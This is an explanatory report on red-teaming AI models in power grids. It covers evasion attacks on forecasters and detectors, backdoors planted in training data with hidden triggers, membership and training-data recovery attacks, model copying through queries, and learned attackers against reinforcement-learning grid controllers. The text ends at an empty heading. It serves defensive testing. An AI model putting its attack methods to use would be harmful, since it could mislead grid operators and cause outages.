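Query access may be easier to get now that more companies run forecasting models on cloud platforms. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* notes that an attacker can query such a service without breaking into the company's network.

Full access is the natural starting point for a company testing its own model. If a thorough search finds no manipulated inputs that do much damage, weaker attackers are unlikely to find any. If it finds some, tests with less access can show whether a realistic attacker could do similar damage.

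But the search has to be thorough. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies a type of neural network for forecasting, including a model that predicts a single customer's hourly electricity use 12 hours ahead with an average error of 6.5% on true data. Across the paper's benchmark datasets, attacks that needed no access to the model could cause at least 33% more error than a standard gradient search that took small steps. Someone with the full model can make any attack an outsider can, so the gradient search must have stopped well short of the worst case. A search gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, so a supplier who reports that a white-box test did little harm should also report how thorough the search was.

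### False data injection and the limits set by physics

Grid engineers worried about false data injection before they worried about attacks on neural networks. False data injection originally targeted state estimation, which checks meter readings against the physical laws that govern the grid.

Suppose 60 MW flows into a substation that consumes no power, and 40 MW and 20 MW flow out on two other lines. If an attacker changes the 40 MW reading to 50 MW, more power appears to leave the substation than enters it. The attacker could hide this by changing the 20 MW reading to 10 MW. But both lines usually have meters at their far ends too, and changing those readings to match makes the flows at the next substations appear unbalanced. The false readings have to be consistent with all related readings, so the attacker needs to know the layout of the network and control several meters at once.

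State estimation software calculates a residual, the gap between the meter readings and the nearest physically possible state of the grid, and raises an alarm when the residual crosses a threshold. The threshold allows for ordinary meter error, so small falsifications can go undetected. Larger ones can too if they are carefully coordinated. Researchers have developed machine-learning detectors to catch false data that passes this physical check, so an attacker then has to evade both the check and the detector.

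This makes grid detectors harder to fool than image classifiers, on which most of the attack methods were developed. Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the two. Changes too faint for a person to notice can quickly defeat an image classifier. When testers apply the same technique to a detector of falsified grid readings, the residual rises and sets off the conventional alarm before the attack reaches a high success rate. Researchers have since designed attacks that evade both checks, but the more reliably the altered data fools the detector, the less it generally keeps of the effect the attacker wanted.

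A test of a learned grid detector should therefore run the conventional check alongside the detector, or the test may exaggerate the danger. Load forecasters have less protection because no physical law determines tomorrow's temperature from yesterday's load, so a check on their inputs can only establish whether the values are plausible.

### An attack on learned detectors

In *HKD-ACPA*, published in November 2026, Ren, Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In their scenario, an attacker damages or disconnects transmission lines and blocks the meter readings from the affected area. A learned detector in the control room must then use the remaining readings to identify the damaged or disconnected lines. The attacker tries to cause errors by falsifying some readings from just outside the blocked area.

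The researchers simulated two standard test networks with 30 and 118 buses (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect). The detector combined three machine-learning models. The attacker could not inspect or query the detector, and had only local measurements and a record of its past outputs. The researchers used this information to build a stand-in for the detector, then used the stand-in to search for damaging changes to the readings. In the main test, the attacker could falsify at most nine readings, each by no more than 25%.

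They scored the detector by F1, which combines missed lines and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that finds 8 of 10 damaged lines and wrongly flags 2 undamaged ones scores 16/20, or 0.8. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated cases on each network.

| Readings falsified by | F1, 30 buses | F1, 118 buses |
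|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Random changes | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| The better of two attacks with query access | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| The new attack, without queries | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Random changes did only between a fifth and a third as much damage as the new attack, much as the worked example would suggest. With only three falsified readings, the attack cut the F1 score on the smaller network by 0.22, compared with 0.26 when it could falsify nine. Much of the damage on that network came from false alarms, as the share of sound lines that the detector wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 50%. In a real control room, such errors could send repair crews to the wrong places.

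The most worrying result is that keeping a detector secret and refusing outside queries did little to protect it in these simulations. The attack without queries beat both query-based attacks in eight of ten comparisons. It lost only on the smaller network, when the attacker could falsify 12 or 15 readings.

Two features of the study make its figures hard to apply to a working control room. First, the detector was mediocre even before any readings were falsified, missing 30% of the damaged lines on the smaller network and 25% on the larger one. Second, the published limits cover the number, place and size of the false readings but do not require them to satisfy the power-flow equations. A conventional check might have caught some of them, and Ren and colleagues recommend adding one. They also suggest authenticating the readings from the most influential points and encrypting or blurring the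 detector's confidence scores so that an eavesdropper learns less from them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can make a model more robust to attacks. The developer searches for damaging inputs, pairs them with the correct answers, and trains the model on them, and may repeat this several times. The aim is to minimize the model's worst error on inputs manipulated within the limit.

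Anand and Pappas found that adversarial training reduced their forecaster's error under attack by up to 10%. The gain is modest, but their attacker was demanding because it could make any change that would not set off an alarm, rather than changes of a fixed size.

Making a model react less to its inputs makes it harder to manipulate, but usually also makes it somewhat less accurate on true data because it responds less to real changes. If the example utility cuts the weight on temperature from 8 to 5 MW per °C, the worst shift drops from 24 to 21 MW. But if tomorrow really is 10 °C hotter than today, the forecast rises by only 50 MW when it should rise by 80, so it is 30 MW too low even without an attack.

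Kortmann and Cramer cite one study of solar forecasts and another of wind forecasts in which adversarial training improved robustness but reduced accuracy. The most systematic figures come from image recognition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a percentage point.

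These percentages do not translate into megawatts, and a load forecaster might lose much less accuracy. But Bunzel's complaint about reporting applies to energy too. Developers usually publish a robust model's accuracy but not the accuracy of the same model trained normally, so a buyer cannot see how much accuracy was lost in making the model robust. A utility offered a "robust" forecaster should ask for both figures.

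### Checking and repairing the inputs

Another defence is to stop bad data before it reaches the model. The simplest checks reject impossible values, sudden jumps, and readings that disagree with a second source. If the example utility bought temperature readings from two suppliers and rejected any that differed by more than 0.5 °C, it could halve the temperature error an attacker could introduce. That would cut the worst shift from 24 to 20 MW.

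Tighter checks also raise more false alarms, since two weather suppliers often disagree by half a degree even when nobody has tampered with their data. Anand and Pappas describe the same trade-off for learned detectors. A low alarm threshold makes operators waste time on harmless readings, while a high one lets an attacker make bigger changes unnoticed. The threshold therefore depends on how many false alarms the company can tolerate.

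*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate defence, which checks a window of 256 hourly readings before a forecasting model uses them. Six small models each analyse a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecaster would have predicted the latest readings from the earlier ones. A seventh combines their results and accepts or rejects the window. If the window is rejected, the software looks for a similar stretch in the same customer's past data and uses it as a guide for smoothing out the suspicious fluctuations.

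The researchers used three sets of real hourly data, covering Romania as a whole, individual electricity customers, and regions and utilities served by PJM. They manipulated the data with two methods, one that queries the forecaster to find misleading inputs and one that generates realistic-looking anomalies. The best version of the detector, built around a forecaster called TimeLLM, had F1 scores from 0.92 to 1.00. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. The anomaly detector supplied with TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, never scored above 0.32, but unlike the new detector, it had not been trained on these attacks. The new detector's complicated design added little. In a separate comparison, an ordinary neural network given the same evidence scored 0.951, compared with 0.965 for the best version.

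Half the windows in these tests were manipulated. Real attacks are much rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice. In that comparison, the best version caught 96.2% of manipulated windows and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean ones. If a utility checks 10,000 windows, of which 10 are manipulated, the detector catches about 10 of them but also rejects about 220 clean ones, giving an F1 score of 0.08. Only about one alarm in 24 would be real, and operators would soon stop investigating them.

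The automatic repair is supposed to make false alarms less disruptive, because the forecast continues without anyone having to investigate. It seems to do this in ordinary conditions, where only 2.1% of repairs made the forecast noticeably worse. But although the repairs reduced the distortion of the inputs by 35% to 83%, the repaired data was still more distorted than a flat line at the true average would be, on all three datasets and for both attacks. The repairs also improved the forecasts, by 39% to 89% with TimeLLM but only 9% to 45% with another forecaster, TimesFM.

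Unusual conditions are the defence's main weakness. During rare events, 9.7% of the repairs made the forecast noticeably worse, and the software found a good enough match in the past data for only 55% of rejected windows. For the other 45%, it fell back on a persistence forecast, which assumes that demand will carry on much as before. In a cold spell like that of February 2021 in Texas, real demand would look suspicious, the past data would contain few similar periods, and a persistence forecast would be dangerously low. A utility considering such a defence should run it on unmanipulated data from its own worst days and count how often it rejects genuine readings.

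The study also tested an LLM that reads the logs of grid devices and reports suspected attacks to a person. On a simulated grid, the LLM found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms in 180 quiet periods, while a set of fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised 8. Because there were only 18 attacks, the LLM's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. It found only two of the four attacks in which someone intercepted measurements and altered them to mislead the control room.

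### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker knows roughly how their defence works, but they did not test an attack designed to get around it. This is a serious gap because, as Zografopoulos and colleagues warn, most defences, including adversarial training, stay fixed once installed. An attacker can probe them for months, learn how they respond and design inputs to suit, so a defence that stops older attacks may do little against new ones. A fair test would give the red team a full description of the defence and let it search again for changes that both fool the forecaster and pass the detector.

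Zografopoulos and colleagues favour moving target defence, in which the company keeps changing something the attacker relies on. It might rotate several detectors trained in different ways and combine their votes, since an input designed to fool one often fails against another. It can also use purpose-built equipment to slightly alter the electrical properties of some lines, so that false readings based on the old properties are no longer physically consistent. But altering the lines can make the grid more expensive to run, and a company that rotates several detectors has to test and maintain all of them.

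### Certified robustness

Even a skilled red team's search can miss the worst case. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of damage. The 24 MW in the worked example is a certificate of this kind, because the formula is simple enough to calculate the worst case exactly, which is rarely possible for neural networks.

One way round this is randomised smoothing. Suppose a detector reads a week of hourly loads, 168 numbers, and classes the week as normal or falsified. Instead of running it once, the company runs it on thousands of copies of the data, adds different random noise to each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* and a share *p* of the copies get the winning answer, that answer cannot change as long as the total change to the data is smaller than

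*R* = *σ* × *Φ*<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

where *Φ*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 10 MW and 90% agreement, *R* is 10 × 1.28, or about 12.8 MW. (In practice the company only estimates *p* from a sample, so it has to use a cautious value, and the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.)

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "total change" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It covers a single reading that is wrong by up to 12.8 MW, but if an attacker alters all 168 readings equally, it covers only 12.8/√168, or just under 1 MW, on each, while the utility's checks let through changes of 20 MW.

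More noise can reduce *R*. If the company doubled the noise to 20 MW and agreement fell to 70%, *R* would shrink to about 10.5 MW. More noise also makes the detector less accurate on true data, a trade-off described in *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applied smoothing to gas sensors. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extended the method to models that forecast a range of possible values, so a load forecaster could have a certificate too. For now, these guarantees are most useful for models with few inputs, or where an attacker could reach only one or two of them.

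### The Mjölnir testbed

Few utilities employ anyone who could run these searches. In April 2026 the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched a testbed called Mjölnir to help utilities test AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. An earlier project, described in *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability* by Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, dealt specifically with deep-learning load forecasters.

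According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), testbed users upload a model and run various adversarial tests on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised it. Users can watch the effects of an attack and measure how much more robust one model is than another. The department intends the testbed for utilities, grid operators, suppliers, laboratories and other qualified organisations. In July it announced Stormbreaker, an extension for LLMs and agents. Interested organisations can write to the AI-FORTS programme, according to the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

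The department's announcement of Mjölnir does not identify the attacks used, the limits on changes to the inputs, or any pass mark. It also omits results, who has used the testbed, what happens to a model after the tests, and who else may see the findings. Press coverage, such as FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, does not provide these details either. Some secrecy about the attacks is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell what a good result means without knowing the limits.

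The example utility should ask about those limits before it uploads its forecaster. The formula's worst shift is 24 MW when tested with temperature errors of up to 1 °C, and 20 MW with errors of up to 0.5 °C. Two suppliers could therefore submit the same model under different limits, and one would appear more robust. The utility should also ask whether it can submit its input checks with the model, because a test of the forecaster alone might include changes that those checks would have stopped.

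## Testing for poisoned training data and leaked information

An evasion test examines a finished model, which has already learned from any poisoned data in its training set. Load forecasters are vulnerable to poisoning because companies keep retraining them on new meter and weather readings, so a false reading that nobody catches becomes training data.

### General poisoning and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, simulated this on three neural networks that imitate dispatch software, which works out the cheapest way for power stations to meet demand. They used only 200 examples from a 200-bus test grid. Their simulated attacker knew the data and roughly how the networks were built, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%. The average gap between the network's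 answer and the best one rose from 11% to 220% in one network and from 2% to 277% in another, and both networks gave answers that broke the grid's physical limits. The third network is designed to keep every answer within those limits, and its gap rose only from 4% to 11%.

Any accuracy test would reveal errors of 200%, but a backdoor is much harder to notice because its errors appear only with a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker puts the trigger, such as a slight zigzag in the readings, at several points in the training data and follows it each time with false values. The model learns to link the two, much as it learns that hot afternoons bring high demand. It then forecasts normally until the trigger appears in its live inputs.

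In the table, the example utility tests three versions of its load forecaster on 365 past days.

| Version | Average error, no trigger | Error with trigger | Average if one test day has the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20.0 MW |
| Generally poisoned | 30 MW | 30 MW | 30.0 MW |
| Backdoored | 20 MW | 150 MW | 20.4 MW |

The utility would notice the generally poisoned version but probably accept the backdoored one. An attacker picks a trigger that is unlikely to occur by chance, so the test days probably don't contain it. Even if one day did, the average error would be (364 × 20 + 150) / 365, or about 20.4 MW, and the utility might blame the one bad day on a public holiday.

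Simulations of energy models show the same pattern. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that forecasts the output of small local sources such as solar panels. On four test networks, its average error without the trigger was only 4% to 16% higher than an unpoisoned model's. Two anomaly detectors scored 0.504 and 0.505 on the poisoned data, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports a small study of a fault detector on a simulated 123-bus network. The backdoored model was 84% accurate on clean data, compared with 87% for the unpoisoned one. A buyer with only the backdoored model would have no reason to find 84% suspicious.

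To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to corrupt the training data and later get the trigger into the live inputs. Someone who can alter live inputs could try evasion instead, but in the simple load formula from the evasion example, changes small enough to pass the utility's checks could shift the forecast by at most 24 MW. With a backdoor, an equally small change can cause a far larger error. The trigger could also be something that occurs without further tampering, such as a particular date.

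### Tracing where the data came from

To trace its data, a company needs records of who measured each dataset, who has held it and who has changed it. It can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single value, and check it before training. Neither step detects readings that were already false when they arrived, so the company also needs a second source to compare them with. The example utility can compare its hourly load with local generation plus net imports, which should be roughly equal.

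The equivalent record for a supplier's model is an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's components. A useful one includes the model version, the training datasets, any pre-trained model the supplier started from, and the code libraries. Mike Woods of the equipment maker GE Vernova recommended such lists in a July 2026 presentation, summarised in the Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026). A list helps a utility find every affected model after someone discovers a poisoned dataset, but it does not show that the datasets are clean.

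### Retraining without the suspect data

If tracing identifies a suspect batch of data, the company can remove it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. This requires the full training data, the training code and enough computing power to train each version several times, because even two training runs on identical data give slightly different models. Unusual readings are a poor guide to which data to suspect, since a record cold spell also produces them and the model needs to learn from it.

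*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTime, a method that automates the search for suspect data. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to train the model on the same kind of false outcome many times, so SafeTime looks for changes that recur more often than the normal daily pattern would explain. In each suspect series, it then replaces the values the model should learn to predict with estimates from the other series, and the company retrains the model.

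One of their tests used 321 real series of electricity consumption, about 30% of them poisoned. They counted an attack as successful when the forecast after a trigger was closer to the attacker's false target than to actual consumption. SafeTime cut the average success rate across six types of forecasting model from 85% to 2%. These backdoors were easier to detect than those in the simulations, because even without a trigger the poisoned models' average error was 66% higher than that of models trained on clean data. SafeTime removed most of that difference.

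The method needs many related series, most of them clean. The example utility's forecaster predicts one total for the whole system, so the utility would have to run the check on readings from individual substations or customers. Even then, the check can miss a narrow attack. When Obioma and colleagues let an attacker test poisoned data against SafeTime in advance, a backdoor in a single electricity series escaped detection and kept nearly all its effect, though the attacker had to give up the other 95 poisoned series.

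### Searching for triggers

A tester can also look for the trigger by searching for one small input pattern that pushes the forecast in the same wrong direction on many different days. The tester needs a guess about what the trigger looks like, as well as the model's weights or at least a great many queries.

Trigger search has worked poorly on forecasting models so far. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from other kinds of model and measured how far each one moved triggered forecasts from the attacker's target. Under the strongest attack on traffic data, a defence based on trigger search increased that distance only from 14.2 to 14.4. The attacker had poisoned only some of the series, so searching across all of them blurred the pattern. Three defences that check live inputs for triggers did little better than guessing. The study also used weather data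 and the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer, but not the total demand that a utility forecasts.

A tester who finds a pattern with a strong effect needs a clean model for comparison before calling it a backdoor. Obioma and colleagues fed triggers to models trained on clean data and found that these models also moved towards the attacker's target. The triggers raised the success rate by 11 percentage points for one attack and 21 for another. In the second attack, the poisoned models reacted no more strongly than the clean ones.

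### Comparing the model with an independent one

The utility can train its own forecaster and compare its outputs with the supplied model's on the same inputs. For this test, the utility needs only the outputs of the supplied model, but it must have training data that the supplier never handled. If both models learn from the same poisoned historical data, they may contain the same backdoor and agree with each other.

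Past test days probably don't contain the trigger, so the comparison has to continue while the model is in use. If the two forecasts normally differ by about 15 MW and the utility investigates any gap above 60 MW, it would catch the 150 MW error in the table but could miss a backdoor that shifts the forecast by 50 MW. Ofgem already suggests comparing models with conventional software to detect drift, so the same comparison could check for both drift and backdoors.

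### When a supplier will not share data or weights

A supplier may refuse to hand over its training data because it contains trade secrets or other customers' readings. The independent comparison still works without this data, and it is probably the best place for most utilities to start. For the other tests, the utility depends on its contract. Woods recommends, among other measures, AI clauses in purchase contracts, disclosure of how suppliers use AI, and checks on components before integration. GE Vernova buys from tens of thousands of suppliers and answers such questions from its own customers, so these recommendations are informed, but they are not evidence that the measures work.

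A contract could require the supplier to keep its training files and their fingerprints, and to run the retraining test in front of an independent laboratory. The supplier could also finish the model's training on data that the utility has verified, though this helps only partly. When Obioma and colleagues further trained backdoored models on clean data, the attack's average success rate across five datasets fell from 80% to 55%.

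Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually offer another way to check what a model was trained on. They let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, so a supplier could in principle prove that it had trained a model on a particular file without showing anyone the file. The proof would not establish that the file was free of poisoned data. In *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, includes the technique among its methods for evaluating AI tools.

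### What a model could leak

A model can also reveal information about its training data. In the energy sector, the most personal information is in customers' meter readings. Detailed readings are enough to infer which appliances a household is running, as Zhang and Mustafa (2026) explain in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*. The readings can also show when people are at home.

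Network layout and protection settings are sensitive for security reasons. An attacker needs the layout to make false grid measurements consistent with one another, and the settings show at what point relays disconnect equipment. A forecaster trained only on demand and weather cannot reveal a relay setting. The example utility's switching assistant might reveal parts of the network if its supplier trained it on old switching plans. (Staff who paste a network diagram into a public chatbot give it away directly, without any attack on a model.)

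### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Models tend to predict their training data slightly better than new data, and a membership test uses this difference to infer whether a customer's data was used in training. The tester collects readings from customers who were in the training data and from others who were not, and measures the model's error on each. To learn what error to expect in each case, the tester trains dozens of similar models, some with a given customer's data and some without. Testers usually report the share of customers in the training data that the test correctly identifies while wrongly flagging very few of the others.

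In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on load forecasters, each trained on data from 20 Portuguese electricity customers. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Tester's data | Newer forecaster (N-HiTS) | Older forecaster (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the customers under test | 73% of members found | 38% |
| Other customers only | 13% | 9% |

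These are the best results from several versions of the test, with no outsider wrongly identified. But each run had only 20 outsiders, so this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly identified 14% of outsiders in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of making no false alarms among 20. Single stretches of readings were much harder to identify than whole customers. The best test found about 7% of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

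The results may not apply to an ordinary utility's model. Leakage fell as the researchers trained on more customers' data, and a utility may have hundreds of thousands of customers. The paper calls the customers households, but it excluded any whose usage averaged below 200 kW. A home uses far less than that, so most were probably businesses.

The attacker also needs a customer's readings before running the test, and learns little more from finding out that a utility used them in training. The test is more useful to the utility, as a warning that its model has memorised individual customers' data. The utility can run the stronger version of the test because it has all the data.

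### Testing whether someone could recover the training data

Recovering the readings themselves would be a worse breach. The clearest results in the energy sector concern federated learning, in which each smart meter or company trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting updates to a central server. This is meant to keep the readings private, but the updates can reveal them.

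For example, a model might forecast a customer's electricity use as 2 × *x* + 0.1, where *x* is a hidden value calculated from earlier readings. If *x* is 0.5, the forecast is 1.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The customer actually used 1.5 kWh, so the error is 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4. With squared error, the update for the constant (0.1) is twice the error, or −0.8, and the update for the weight (2) is −0.8 × *x*, or −0.4. The server divides −0.4 by −0.8 to get *x* = 0.5 and calculates the forecast of 1.1 kWh. It then halves the constant's update to get the error and subtracts that from the forecast to get the customer's actual use of 1.5 kWh.

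Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with full neural networks and real electricity data in *TS-Inverse*. When an update came from a single example, they recovered almost exactly the day of readings the model was learning to predict, and the previous day's readings with an error of about 8%. When each update averaged four examples, the errors rose to about 13% and 55%. Adding knowledge of typical consumption patterns brought them down to about 2% and 14%, so averaging a few examples is not reliable protection. The server in these tests knew the model's design and weights, and the researchers repeated each test only two or three times.

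An outsider who can only use a finished model never sees these updates. The best-known cases of training data being extracted from finished models involve LLMs, which can repeat passages of their training text word for word. A common test is to plant invented records in the training data and try to make the model reproduce them. The supplier of the switching assistant could include a few invented substations and check whether any prompt makes the model output their names.

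### Testing whether someone could copy the model

A model is worth protecting from copying because an attacker with a copy can search for damaging inputs in private. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how an attacker can send the model many chosen inputs, record the outputs and train a new model to imitate them, whether or not the attacker knows what data the original was trained on. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also covers methods that don't require queries, such as using information that leaks from the hardware. Both are general surveys of AI security, not experiments on energy models. In the energy sector, Ren and colleagues used a stand-in for the real model to attack a detector of damaged lines, but the published scores measure how much the attack harmed the detector, not how closely the stand-in matched it.

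To test whether its model can be copied, the company gives a tester the same access as an ordinary user and a fixed number of queries. The tester builds a copy and compares its outputs with the original's on new inputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls this comparison estimating fidelity. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a good copy also reproduces the original's mistakes.

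A tester could copy the simple load formula from the evasion example with four queries. The tester submits an ordinary day, then raises one input at a time. If an extra 100 MW in yesterday's load raises the forecast by 50 MW, the weight is 0.5. Two more queries give the weights for last week's load and the temperature, and the ordinary day then gives the constant. If the utility rounded its forecasts to the nearest 10 MW, the tester would know the 0.5 only to within 0.1, but could narrow that with a few more queries. A limit on queries would not stop this either, because four queries are too few to be noticed. A limit could help protect a neural network, which may take thousands of queries to copy well, so the company should test with its normal limits in place.

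## Measuring the effect of an attack on the grid

An evasion or poisoning test shows how wrong a model's output can become, but customers lose power only if nothing else corrects the error in time. Dispatchers, reserve generators and protection relays can make up for some very large errors, but a small error can cause a blackout when the grid has very little spare capacity.

Suppose two identical lines supply one district of the example utility, and each can carry 100 MW. An attack makes the district's forecast 40 MW too low, so planners expect 100 MW of demand when the actual figure is 140 MW. Each line carries 70 MW, and the error does no harm as long as the utility can find the extra power. A month later, one of the lines is out of service for maintenance. The planners would start a small local power station if they expected demand above 100 MW, but a second attack lowers the forecast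 from 105 MW to 95 MW, so the station stays off. The remaining line has to carry 105 MW, which is 5% over its limit. Dispatchers can disconnect 5 MW of demand if they notice in time. Otherwise, a relay eventually trips the line and the district loses all 105 MW.

Engineers measure this harm as unserved energy, which is unmet demand multiplied by its duration. Over three hours, it would be 15 MWh if the dispatchers act and 315 MWh if the line trips. The first attack caused four times the forecast error but no unserved energy.

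To measure the effect of an attack, testers need to run the same day twice, once with the attack and once without, and compare what happens to the grid. The test should include the other controls, because they can stop many errors. For example, *FLARE* (2026) tested LLMs that propose how to restore power on a simulated local network. A guard checked each proposal by calculating the resulting power flows. The paper reports that the guard rejected 15,706 proposals, 15,142 of which would have been unsafe, and that no unsafe action reached the simulated grid. Testing the LLMs alone would have made the whole system look very dangerous. Testers should also record what the guard rejects, because the results for the whole system would not show how much it relied on the guard.

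### How testers score an AI controller in simulation

Software simulation is the cheapest way to make such comparisons. A program calculates the power flow on every line, so testers can black out a simulated grid thousands of times without damaging anything. Much of the published work on AI controllers uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions for automatic grid controllers also run on Grid2Op.

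Many of these controllers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, usually five minutes of simulated time, the controller receives an observation that includes demand, generation and the flow on each line. It then chooses an action, such as switching a line, adjusting a generator or rearranging the connections inside a substation. Rearranging these connections changes the routes that power takes. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) states that this costs less than changing generation. The simulator calculates how the grid responds and returns a reward and the next observation. Training makes the controller more likely to choose actions that lead to high rewards.

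A line's loading is its current divided by its limit. In the 2026 competition, a line could stay above 100% for up to three steps, or 15 minutes, before it tripped, and it tripped at once above 200%. When a line trips, the power it was carrying moves to other lines and may overload them.

The simplest score is survival time, the number of steps before a blackout. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) uses it to compare controllers. A Grid2Op run ends when the grid can no longer meet demand, so survival time does not distinguish between losing one district and losing the whole grid.

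L2RPN scores also include costs, with a large penalty for demand left unserved by a blackout. On the 2022 scale, doing nothing scored 0 and completing every scenario scored 80. A controller could reach 100 only by also minimising energy losses and operating costs. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports an average score of 41 for the controller TopoAgent, which survived for a median of 1,232 steps, compared with 229 steps for doing nothing. The scoring rules have changed between competitions, so a score of 41 from 2022 is not comparable with a score from 2026. The simulator does not include crews to restore supply after a blackout, so these scores are a poor estimate of unserved energy on a real grid.

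### Falsifying what the controller observes

Testers can leave the simulated grid alone and alter only the readings that reach the controller. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for running critical networks, has developed a test of this kind. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, applied it to an existing reinforcement-learning controller on a 14-bus grid. They averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks, and disturbed the readings in three ways:

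- *Random errors.* A reading goes missing or becomes inaccurate, for half an hour on average, much as it might when a meter fails.
- *Small deliberate changes.* At every step, software queries the controller to find changes of up to 10% that make its preferred action look less attractive.
- *A learned attacker.* A second reinforcement-learning program chooses when and how to attack. It can replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use changes of up to 10% to push the controller towards a particular action.

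| Disturbance | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Survival time and total reward, compared with no disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors (80% chance of a new one at each step) | 27 | Above 90% |
| Small deliberate changes | 2 | Above 90% |
| Learned attacker | 53 | Below 30% |

The learned attacker changed only twice as many decisions as the random errors did, but it did far more damage because it had learned when a wrong decision would do the most harm. Counting only the changed decisions would have badly underestimated the damage. The small deliberate changes may have done little harm because the search looked only one step ahead.

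The result for the learned attacker is probably too pessimistic for a real control room, because the published test had no range checks, which would catch many of the zeros and very large numbers.

Tjhay and colleagues also measured recovery by comparing the disturbed grid with the same grid under no attack. In one run, the two grids matched again about 20 steps (100 minutes) after a large disturbance. After a smaller disturbance later in the run, they took about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) to match. Testers therefore need to measure recovery time separately from the size of the initial disturbance.

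### Removing lines

Grid operators normally plan so that losing any single line or generator won't overload the rest, a principle known as N-1. An opponent program can test a controller against such losses by disconnecting lines in the simulated grid. The L2RPN competition introduced an opponent in its 2020 robustness challenge, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) found that some controllers trained against an opponent took preventive action.

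The results depend heavily on how the opponent chooses which power lines to remove. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an opponent to pick the lines whose loss would do the most harm. One of their targets was the PARL controller, which had won a 2020 competition. It completed all 864 steps (three days) when nobody attacked. It survived for an average of 104 steps when the opponent removed lines at random, and 7 against the trained opponent.

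They also checked whether an opponent trained against one controller could defeat another. The table shows how many steps two other competition entries survived.

| Opponent trained against | KAIST controller (first place) | NANYANG controller (third place) |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 790 | 451 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 |
| A basic controller | 444 | 409 |

The third-placed controller did much worse in normal conditions but survived longer against two of the three opponents, including the one trained to defeat it. A utility could not have learned this from the competition ranking. The opponents also worked against controllers they had not faced before, so keeping a controller's design secret would have done little to protect it. Ren and colleagues found much the same for systems that detect damaged lines.

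Adversarial training against the learned opponent raised the KAIST controller's average survival under attack from 46 steps to 333. Its performance without an attack also improved, from 738 steps to the full 864, whereas adversarial training often makes forecasting models less accurate on true data. When the controller was trained against random line removals instead, it survived the learned opponent for only 24 steps. The test covered only ten scenarios. Since 333 steps is about 28 hours, the grid usually blacked out within three days even under the improved controller.

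### A controller that avoided being attacked

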